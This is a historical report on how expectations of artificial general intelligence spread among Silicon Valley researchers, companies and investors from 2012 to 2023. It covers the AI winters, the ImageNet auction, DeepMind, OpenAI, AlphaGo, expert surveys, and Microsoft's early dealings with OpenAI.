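# How Silicon Valley came to expect human-level AI, 2012 to 2023

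## What AGI and "timelines" mean, and why the words were avoided before 2012

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Around 2012, most people in Silicon Valley thought the idea that it would arrive within a few decades was fringe. By the end of 2023, several of the largest technology companies had named AGI as a goal, and many of their leaders expected it soon. In this report, "Silicon Valley" means the linked companies, laboratories and investors of the US technology industry, including Microsoft, based near Seattle, and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London.

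Researchers before 2012 had reason to avoid the subject because an earlier generation had promised machines with human abilities, missed its own deadlines and lost much of its funding. That history affected what researchers were willing to say, so it is harder to find out what they believed.

### Defining AGI and timelines

The definition above, which TIME used in a 2023 profile of DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, is loose. *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025), a critical article in MIT Technology Review, quotes the AI scientist Christopher Symons, who objects that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people's abilities differ. Legg, who proposed the term for a book title, admitted that he had no especially clear definition in mind and thought of AGI more as a field of study than as something to build. Others have defined it to suit their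 purposes. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft treats AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Two people can therefore agree about how fast the technology is advancing and still give very different dates for AGI.

A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. A year alone doesn't show how sure the person is, so a useful timeline includes a probability. In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. That is a median, meaning that he put as much probability on later dates (or on never) as on earlier ones. A LessWrong exchange headed *Just 50 years?* gives his mode, or single most likely year, as 2025. The two figures are compatible because putting some probability on dates far in the future pulls the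 median later than the mode.

In 2011, Legg put even odds on AGI within seventeen years, a short timeline at a time when most AI researchers dismissed such predictions. Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, had given a much longer one on a 1984 conference panel. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) prints the transcript. Ten years before the panel, Schank had told a colleague that he could reach his research goals in a decade. By 1984 he thought he might not reach them in fifty years, that is, until 2034 or later. The comparison with Legg is rough, since Schank was talking about his own goals and gave no probability. "Short" and "long" are also relative, and the years they imply have changed since, so the terms mean little without specific years.

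### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud, who was worried about arms races, argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI, either of which might arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century, would let rival states build up arsenals so fast that each would feel pressure to strike first. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

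Few people noticed the term, and it was later invented a second time. In about 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in a 2011 post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, that their working title was "Real AI" and that he knew it was too controversial. It implied that narrow AI, the kind built for one task, wasn't real. He emailed friends for suggestions. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and Goertzel took it without much enthusiasm. He had already ruled out "strong AI", the phrase favored by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, because it implied that other researchers' systems were weak and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

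Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about AGI in the early 2000s put a person on the "lunatic fringe". Even when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, he said, they met "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences".

### The AI winters

Skeptical researchers had heard such promises before. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, forecast that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organization. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Thomas Haigh (2023) describes that forecast and the funding setbacks that followed. In 1966 a US scientific panel issued a damning assessment of machine translation, and American funding for it dried up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a report for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted grounds to withdraw funding from a leading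 AI laboratory in Edinburgh. That same year, for separate reasons, Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military use.

An "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse after failed promises. Popular histories say the first one lasted from 1974 to 1980, but Haigh, a historian of computing, doubts that it happened. Membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. A few famous laboratories may have suffered, but the field as a whole was growing quickly.

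Nobody disputes the second collapse. In the early 1980s companies rushed into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and the US government began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about a billion dollars. At the 1984 panel, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case that he did not think very likely. Within five years, the government programs would fail, the startups would go under, the large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people were already calling this the "AI Winter".

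Schank explained how it might come about. Companies such as Exxon, Xerox and Hewlett-Packard had set up AI groups, often staffed by people with little training in the field. These groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain to senior Defense Department officials. An official from the Pentagon's research agency assured the same audience that government funding would probably continue.

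It did not last. The market for specialized AI computers collapsed in 1987, and a new head of the agency's computing office severely cut AI research. Investors stopped backing startups. Haigh (2024) found in *Between the Booms* that attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

McDermott was also right about the renaming. Firms that kept their rule-based systems sold them in the 1990s as "business logic". Researchers who revived neural networks, programs loosely modeled on connected brain cells, were more likely to call their work machine learning than AI. The label was partly sincere, since many researchers had thought of themselves as working on machine learning or pattern recognition since the 1950s, often in engineering schools with little connection to AI. It was also practical, because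 machine learning could be judged on a bounded task without any promise about human minds. One such task was reading the digits on bank checks, which a neural network from Bell Labs was doing commercially by 1996. By 2005 some computer scientists avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence", for fear of being taken for fantasists.

Forecasts fell out of favor for much the same reason. Simon's deadline had passed in 1985, and he had clearly missed it. A researcher who named a new date for human-level AI had little to gain from a grant committee and risked looking like the people who had brought on the last collapse. Haigh quotes the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks on the result: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more."

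### The circle that kept discussing AGI

Brooks was exaggerating slightly. A few people kept talking about it, mostly outside the leading university departments and the large companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and soon turned it toward preventing an AI catastrophe. The investor Peter Thiel was an early donor. These people also had a regular public event, the Singularity Summit, which ran from 2006 to 2012 according to the non-profit group Globaia. The "singularity" is the idea that AI will improve itself in a runaway loop and transform the world, which goes well beyond AGI. Kurzweil expects it in 2045.

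The audience overlapped with that of nanotechnology, which was also speculative. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotech and AI*, a post written shortly before one of the summits, discusses whether nanotechnology or AI would come first, a question people had been debating at the institute's meetings for twenty years. Foresight also keeps Gubrud's 1997 paper in its archive.

Goertzel worked closer to academic research. In 2008 he helped start an annual Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, which the organizers often timed to coincide with mainstream AI meetings. He told MIT Technology Review that the book alone might have been forgotten, but the conference returned every year with more students. He also did some work for Thiel's hedge fund and used the chance to argue for AGI. At the time, Thiel was also hearing from Yudkowsky that AGI would kill everybody.

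The circle disagreed about whether AGI would be good and when it would arrive. In the LessWrong exchange about Legg's forecast, one commenter said they found Legg's arguments more persuasive than most people at the Singularity Institute did. The circle had unusual access to money for its size. Legg left the circle for industry in 2010, when he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

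### Possible, soon, in public, with money

People and companies can think AGI is possible, expect it soon, say so in public, or spend money on it without doing all four. Accounts of this history often treat these as the same thing.

Schank, for instance, devoted his career to machine intelligence, but by 1984 he did not expect to see his goals met soon. Legg says he formed his forecast around the turn of the century, while working as a software engineer, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He stated it on record about a decade later, in an interview. Public statements can also overstate what people believe. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of imminent AGI is central to AI companies' pitch to investors, which would give executives a reason to sound confident whatever they privately think.

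Spending is the easiest of the four to misread, and IBM's work on speech recognition shows why. In the 1970s minicomputers were taking business from IBM, and the company wanted new uses for its large, expensive mainframes. Transcribing speech needed a lot of computing power, so IBM paid for a research group under Fred Jelinek. The group built a statistical model that estimated how likely one word was to follow another, and did not try to make a machine understand language. It trained the model on whatever text it could find, including 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand, though a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence.

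This was an ancestor of today's language models, but Haigh points out that IBM did not think of the work as AI. The company spent money for years on a technology that later mattered a great deal to AGI, and it did so to sell mainframes. When a technology company buys an AI startup or a warehouse full of chips, the purchase is good evidence that its managers expect useful products. Showing that they expect AGI requires further evidence, such as an internal email or a dated forecast.

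### Why records from the time count for more

Much of the testimony about the years before 2012 comes from people who did very well afterwards. Legg described the "lunatic fringe" in 2020, when he was chief scientist of a famous laboratory owned by Google. Founders benefit from a story of being mocked and then proved right, because it makes them look far-sighted and encourages investors and recruits to trust their next prediction.

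Legg's memory could still be accurate. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning team, told MIT Technology Review that he used to think talk of AGI was loony, and he has no obvious reason to invent that. It is less certain how widespread the ridicule was, because accounts from nearer the time are milder. In his 2011 post, Goertzel wrote that the term seemed to be catching on reasonably well, among scientists as well as futurists. In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview by Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he recalled a generally positive response to the term. Goertzel was promoting AGI and may have described its reception too favorably, and people could accept the term without expecting the technology soon. Still, his accounts suggest that the scorn was not uniform.

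People also misremember dates when they have nothing to gain by it. In a 2011 post, Goertzel wrote that he met Gubrud at a conference in 2010, but in a 2013 interview he said they met at the 2009 conference. The post dates his book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. Errors of a year or two matter when the question is whether someone came to expect AGI before or after a particular technical result.

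The supposed first AI winter shows how far such errors can spread. The laboratories that lost military money in the 1970s also had the researchers and graduates most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Haigh suggests that people came to remember those laboratories' bad decade as the history of the whole field. Membership figures later called that history into question.

Emails, posts, papers and interviews from the period have a great advantage over memoirs because the people writing or speaking did not yet know how things would turn out. But people write public posts for an audience, and researchers before 2012 had good reason to keep quiet about AGI, so the lack of a forecast from someone is weak evidence that they did not have one. Private correspondence is often more candid. Recollections are still useful for what nobody wrote down at the time, and they deserve more trust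 when the story makes the speaker look worse, or when someone from the other side of the argument tells it the same way.

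## 2012 to 2017: companies buy deep learning while most of the industry dismisses AGI

In the fall of 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a margin that surprised their field. By December four companies were bidding for them. Over the next five years the large technology companies spent heavily on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Most people in those companies still thought AGI was decades or centuries away. Those who expected it sooner worked mainly at two laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, and near the top of Google.

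### The ImageNet result

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of hand-labeled photographs. A program had to sort each photo into one of 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. It could make five guesses per photo, and the "top-5 error" is the share of photos for which all five were wrong. In *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) reported a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up had 26.2%.

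Earlier entrants had mostly written their own rules for finding features in a picture, such as edges and textures, and then trained a fairly simple program to sort photos by those features. The Toronto network, later known as AlexNet, learned its features from the raw pixels. Its first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors. The network slid every filter across the picture and recorded where it matched. Later layers combined these matches into larger patterns, and the last layer gave a probability for each category.

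The filters started out random. In training, the network predicted the category of a labeled photo, and a standard procedure then adjusted each of its roughly 60 million internal numbers slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. The network went through 1.2 million photos many times, which took five to six days on two gaming graphics cards.

Little of this was new in principle. Bell Labs had used a similar network to read checks in the 1990s. The Toronto group had far more labeled pictures, much faster chips and some recent tricks, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training so that it didn't just memorize the photos. Other groups soon adopted the approach. By 2015 the best program's error rate was 3.5%, compared with about 5% for people, according to *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the White House's National Science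 and Technology Council. Deep learning clearly worked when it had a huge set of examples with the right answers attached. The contest was much weaker evidence that it would work for planning, conversation or scientific reasoning, for which no such set existed.

### What the companies were buying

By 2000 most researchers had given up on neural networks, and some who still worked on them avoided the term in their papers so as not to annoy other scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, had spent years asking his university to hire a second professor in the area, without success. The journalist Cade Metz (2021) reports in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* that days after the paper came out, the Chinese search company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million for a few years' work. Hinton asked if he could look for other offers. He then set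 up a company with three employees and no products, and auctioned it by email from a casino hotel at Lake Tahoe during a large AI conference there.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid in Hinton's auction. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he wanted to work at Google.

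The companies wanted better products. The University of Toronto's announcement of the sale, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, lists speech recognition, computer vision and language understanding as uses for Hinton's research. Hinton said he was excited to help Google "make systems that help people". Neither he nor the university mentioned human-level AI. Metz writes that Hinton privately hoped for much more, including machines that could carry on a conversation and perhaps solve problems people couldn't, but Google could want better image search without sharing those hopes.

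Other companies followed. In 2013 Facebook hired Yann LeCun, who had built the check-reading network at Bell Labs, to run a new AI laboratory, and in 2014 Baidu hired Andrew Ng. In 2016 executives were still describing AI as a way to improve products. The National Science and Technology Council quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying the company was applying machine learning to search, ads, YouTube and its app store. The council found that many technology chief executives shared this view, including Ginni Rometty of IBM, who was betting her company on AI.

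### DeepMind

DeepMind's founders, by contrast, asked investors for money to build AGI. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people, describes how they got it. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Thiel, who belonged to the small circle already discussing AGI, became DeepMind's first major investor when he and his firm put in £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

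About two years later, Hassabis met Elon Musk, who ran the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla. Musk said he wanted to colonize Mars so people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work only if superintelligent machines didn't follow them there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. He had started to take the danger seriously, but the investment doesn't show when he thought such machines would arrive.

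To show what it could do, DeepMind built a system that learned to play old Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible move of the joystick, a neural network estimated the total points the program could expect from then on. After every move, the program compared its estimate with a better-informed one:

points just scored + γ × (highest estimate for any move on the next screen)

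Here γ is a number slightly below 1, which makes points scored further in the future count for less. Training adjusted the network to shrink the gap between the two estimates. The program also stored its past moves and trained on random samples of them, so it didn't learn only from the last few seconds of play. In a December 2013 paper, DeepMind reported that the system beat earlier programs on six of the seven games tested and an expert human player on three. DeepMind used the same design for every game, which was unusual, but had to train a separate network for each one.

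Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, wanted to buy DeepMind after seeing a demonstration. Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, but after the bidding for Hinton's group he decided he had to sell. He and his co-founders required that the buyer not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money but refused the conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $650 million.

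Google's agreement to terms about AGI is weak evidence that its managers expected AGI soon. A company that thought AGI was a century away would give up almost nothing by promising to have it supervised. Google also had another reason to accept the terms, because it was getting a talented research group with a working demonstration.

Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, had put even odds on human-level AI by 2028. He told TIME in 2023 that he often raised AGI and its risks with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". He wanted colleagues who were comfortable thinking beyond current technology. These conversations probably put off some skeptics, so opinion inside DeepMind would have been a poor guide to opinion in the field.

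Legg said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, had also thought he was "pretty crazy" to make that forecast, although both changed their minds in 2023. This fits Metz's account that Hinton and Hassabis disagreed about whether AGI was a valid goal, even though they worked for the same parent company from 2014.

### Page, Brin and Kurzweil

Google's founders did not find AGI ridiculous. In December 2012, the month of the auction, the company hired Ray Kurzweil as a director of engineering. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which had led Legg to his own forecast, predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029. Kurzweil was hired to work on language understanding, which Google needed for search whether or not his prediction was right. Hiring him doesn't show that Google agreed with him, only that publicly predicting AGI within two decades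 did not disqualify someone from a senior post there.

Sergey Brin, Google's other founder, was more cautious, though he paid for research toward AGI. In a public conversation with the investor Vinod Khosla in July 2014, he said people should presume that machines would someday be able to reason and think better than humans. He added that computer scientists had been promising this for decades without delivering, and that it would be foolish to predict when it would happen.

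Page and Musk argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, according to Metz and colleagues, whose account draws on two of the guests. Page said that people would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until the best one won. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favors humans over digital forms of life, and the two men stopped speaking soon afterward. Both assumed that such machines were possible, but they disagreed about whether the machines would be good. Metz and colleagues don't report when either man expected them to arrive.

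### OpenAI's launch and reception

Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, had written two blog posts about the danger earlier that year. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He wrote that it was probably decades away, but that it was hard to hold a strong opinion about whether it would take ten years or a hundred. He argued that because nobody understood how human intelligence worked, researchers might be completely off track or just "one algorithm away". Neural networks had already done better than he expected at captioning photos and playing video games, and he was surprised that most people were so unimpressed.

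A few weeks after the argument with Page, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers. Musk was unhappy that Google owned DeepMind outright and that he no longer had any control over it. The dinner led to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that launched in December 2015.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce a $1 billion commitment, because a smaller number would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk chose the $1 billion figure partly to impress people, so it is a poor measure of how much anyone was prepared to spend on AGI in 2015.

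Altman remembers the reception as hostile. In *Sam Altman*, a March 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said people thought OpenAI's founders were "batshit insane" for announcing that they would work on AGI. He recalled that an eminent scientist at a large company's AI laboratory had privately messaged reporters to say that OpenAI's people weren't very good and that talking about AGI was ridiculous. Altman didn't name the scientist, so the story is hard to check. The founders' launch announcement was fairly restrained. They wrote about human-level AI but said it was hard to predict when it might come within reach.

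Musk was bolder in private. In February 2016 he emailed OpenAI's leaders about their main rival, DeepMind, and OpenAI (2024) published the email during a legal fight with him. He put the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" in two to three years at perhaps no more than 50%, but likely above 10%. He did not define a "deep mind", and he may have been exaggerating because he was urging his colleagues to hurry. OpenAI also chose which emails to release. Even so, Musk took seriously the possibility of something like AGI by 2019, although Altman had publicly said it was probably decades away.

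### AlphaGo

Less than three weeks later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Chess programs had beaten champions largely by looking ahead through enormous numbers of moves. That doesn't work well in Go, because a player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn, compared with about 35 in chess.

AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the human's next move 57% of the time. This "policy network" then played many games against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favor the moves that led to wins. A second network, the "value network", learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

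During a match, the program combined these networks with a search. The policy network picked out promising moves, and the program followed them several moves ahead. It scored each resulting position using both the value network's estimate and the result of a quick simulated game played to the end. It used these scores to update its ratings of the earlier moves, spent more time on the lines that scored well, and then played the move it had explored most often.

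AlphaGo won the match 4–1 in March 2016. Metz and colleagues put the online audience at 200 million and write that most researchers had expected such a win to take another ten years. Being wrong by a decade about Go gave those researchers some reason to doubt their other forecasts.

Many experts still saw AlphaGo as a narrow system, and they had good reason. Go has exact rules, so a computer can simulate it perfectly. Both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner. AlphaGo could play itself millions of times and learn each time whether it had won. Doctors and managers never get to practice their work this way. AlphaGo also couldn't play chess or explain its moves.

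Seven months after the match, the National Science and Technology Council listed strategic games as an application of narrow AI, alongside translation and image recognition. The council wrote that each application seemed to need its own methods, so nobody had managed to extend one into general intelligence. It said it was "tempting but incorrect" to assume that a machine that succeeded at one task had much broader abilities.

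One reply to this was Altman's complaint in 2015 that people kept redefining intelligence whenever a program got good at something, as they had with chess, and so never noticed any progress. The council itself acknowledged that people often stop regarding a problem as AI once someone has solved it. DeepMind also soon weakened the claim that every application needs its own methods. In December 2017 it presented AlphaZero, a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone and beat the best programs at all three. However, these were still board games with explicit rules, which most human work doesn't have.

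### What the skeptics said at the time

The best-known dismissal came from Ng, by then Baidu's chief scientist. He told Splinter in February 2015, for *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a real problem in hundreds or thousands of years, but he couldn't see how to do anything useful about it now. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference on March 9, 2016, hours after AlphaGo won its first game against Lee.

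Ng was mainly talking about danger, and a person can think AI is harmless and still expect it to match people soon. But he clearly didn't expect human-level AI soon. He also didn't dismiss AI in general. At both events he warned that it would take people's jobs, and he told Splinter that this might happen much faster than it had during industrialization.

A White House report from October 2016 is the closest thing to an official record of industry opinion. In it, the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" was that AGI would not arrive for at least decades, and the council agreed. The cover letter called AGI very unlikely in the next 20 years. The council had held five public workshops and received 161 written responses from a request for comments, but it cited no poll to support the word "consensus". It reported that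 expert opinion ranged from 2030 to centuries away, a range that began two years after Legg's median of 2028.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, polled AI researchers in March 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association of AI researchers sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are chosen for their long and significant records in the field, asking them when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". The poll defined this as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 said never.

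Etzioni concluded that 92.5% of the experts put superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon, and that few of them saw AI as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had answered "more than 25 years" himself and was very worried. He and Dafoe also pointed out that Etzioni could just as easily have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

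The poll is also a weak guide to when fellows expected AGI, because it asked about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar. A fellow could have expected AGI in 20 years and superintelligence in 30, and would have counted as a skeptic. In addition, most people who received the question didn't answer it. The poll is still useful evidence that senior researchers did not expect machines to overtake people soon, since none of the 80 who answered expected superintelligence by 2026.

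The poll comments also show how some researchers talked about people who disagreed with them. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* quotes a fellow who was tempted to call Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose definition the poll used, "the 'Donald Trump' of AI". Etzioni printed the remark in his article and later apologized to Bostrom for it. This lends some support to Altman's and Legg's memories, because a senior researcher mocked Bostrom anonymously and Etzioni was at first willing to publish it.

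Other researchers were more polite, and some agreed. A commenter on *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a 2015 forum thread, summarized a talk in which LeCun said that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was. That year, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* listed respected professors and industry scientists who had made strong statements about superintelligence. Some were listed because they thought superintelligence would be extremely dangerous and others because they thought it was near, so the list can't show how many had short timelines, but it does show that a prominent researcher could discuss the subject openly.

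### Why AGI looked far away

The skeptics had better arguments than the line about Mars. Ng's main one was that machines needed far more data than people did. He told Splinter that translation systems had been trained on nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated much worse than people who had seen a tiny fraction of it. More data could not fix this, because there was hardly any left. He concluded that people must learn by a very different method, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas".

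Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat* that almost all of deep learning's economic value still came from supervised learning, in which people give the machine examples with the correct answers. AlexNet was trained this way, but nobody has a million such examples for most of what people do. One of the fellows in Etzioni's poll said that programs could beat people at single problems, but that the world isn't neatly divided into such problems.

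The systems failed at things that children can do. Etzioni told Inverse, a science news site, about a $50,000 competition to build a program that could pass an eighth-grade science test, which his institute's own system had failed. About 8,000 teams entered, and none scored above 60%, even though they had to answer only the multiple-choice questions. Image recognition was also fragile. The National Science and Technology Council described pictures that looked like random noise to a person but that a network would confidently label as a particular object. This suggested that the networks did not recognize objects the way people do.

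Another reason for doubt was the record of missed forecasts. The council cited another of Herbert Simon's, from 1957, that a computer would outplay people at chess within 10 years, which in fact took 40. Anyone who predicted that AGI would arrive in the 2020s had to explain why this time was different. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2017) wrote that AGI was "still a pipe dream", too difficult to achieve in the foreseeable future, but that it might happen one day.

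Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Hinton's two students from the auction, accepted much of this case even though he was trying to build AGI. In a February 2016 exchange that OpenAI has published, he replied to an optimistic email from Musk by writing that AI could not yet be built "because we lack key ideas". He wrote that researchers still had to work out how machines could learn without labeled examples, apply what they had learned to new tasks, and keep learning over time. Machines were also doing "pretty badly" with language. He thought large clusters of computers helped but mattered less than talented people.

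These arguments show that the systems of 2016 were far short of AGI and that researchers didn't know how to close the gap, but not how long closing it would take. Ng gave no reason for moving from "we need new ideas" to "maybe hundreds of years", and nobody can say in advance how long a missing idea will take to find. Dafoe and Russell gave an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, probably the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the prospect of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

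### Sutskever, Musk and Zuckerberg in 2017

By the summer of 2017, Sutskever put more weight on computing power. On July 12 he argued in an email to Musk and Brockman that the simplest early idea in AI, the neural network, had been right all along and had only needed modern hardware. If so, earlier researchers might have failed only because their computers were too slow, which made the long history of failure less discouraging. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he now expected researchers to find them once they could run large enough experiments in seven to ten days each.

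He wrote that hardware for deep learning would get ten times faster every year for four or five years. He thought a laboratory with the right algorithm might have enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI" in as little as four years, but that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments. Those estimates put AGI in 2023 to 2025 at the earliest. He thought the hardware could cost less than $10 billion. OpenAI had 600 graphics chips at the time, and he estimated that one of Google's AI groups had about 100,000.

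Sutskever was asking for money, which is a reason to discount his optimism. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem, and AI programs would consistently win programming competitions. None of this had happened by July 2020.

That same month Musk and Zuckerberg quarreled publicly about AI. Musk had recently told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilization. Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence Again* (2017) reports that Zuckerberg said in a live broadcast that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter on July 25 that he had discussed this with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited".

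Zuckerberg was thinking about products. According to Silicon Republic's *AI bunfight erupts*, he expected AI to bring many improvements within five to ten years, such as safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. In their public exchange, he and Musk disagreed about whether AI was dangerous, but neither said when he expected it to match people. Musk had received Sutskever's email, with its dates, thirteen days before his tweet.

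## 2015 to 2023: how Microsoft went from doubting OpenAI to funding it

Microsoft's executives argued about OpenAI by email for years before the company invested in it. Many of those emails became public in 2026 through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had paid for, and Microsoft of helping them. The exhibits are a partial record, and GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site that went through more than 200 of them, points out that Musk's side selected them to support his claims.

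Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Microsoft cared about profit and control, so they had no particular reason to file an email in which an executive guessed when AGI would arrive. The absence of such emails from the filings is therefore weak evidence that nobody wrote one. Microsoft argued that it had taken a large risk on OpenAI, and its executives' early doubts supported that argument. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A verdict on those grounds doesn't settle what anyone at Microsoft believed.

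### The discount of 2016

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, noticed OpenAI as soon as it launched in December 2015. "Did we get called to participate?" he asked his team. Amazon's cloud business, which rents computers to other companies, was on OpenAI's list of donors. Microsoft's competing business, Azure, was trying to catch up.

By the following summer OpenAI was paying Amazon $10 million for $50 million worth of computing. Microsoft offered $60 million worth for the same price. GeekWire reports that Microsoft's first proposal also required OpenAI to "evangelize" Azure, and that Musk told Sam Altman this made him "feel nauseous". Altman replied that Microsoft had already agreed to drop the condition. Microsoft and OpenAI announced a partnership in November 2016.

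Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. In an internal slide deck from August 2016, its staff described the benefits they hoped to get in return, none of which depended on OpenAI building AGI. They wanted to take a well-known customer from Amazon, draw attention to Azure's new graphics chips, and reach developers and startups that didn't use Microsoft's products. They also thought OpenAI's research would improve Microsoft's reputation in AI.

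### Altman asks for $300 million to play Dota 2

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a program to play it using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method DeepMind had used for Atari games and Go. The program learned by playing against copies of itself.

In August 2017 the program beat a professional player, Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, at the Dota 2 world championship. PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2* explains that they played one against one, a much simpler version of the game. The win answered one objection to AlphaGo, since Dota players can see only part of the map and act continuously instead of taking turns. But Dota, like Go, was still a game that a computer could practice endlessly.

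Nadella emailed Altman his congratulations the same day. Altman soon replied, proposing a joint project on the full five-against-five game. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes his estimate that it would need "something like $300M at Azure list prices", of which OpenAI could pay only part. He told Nadella the result would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI".

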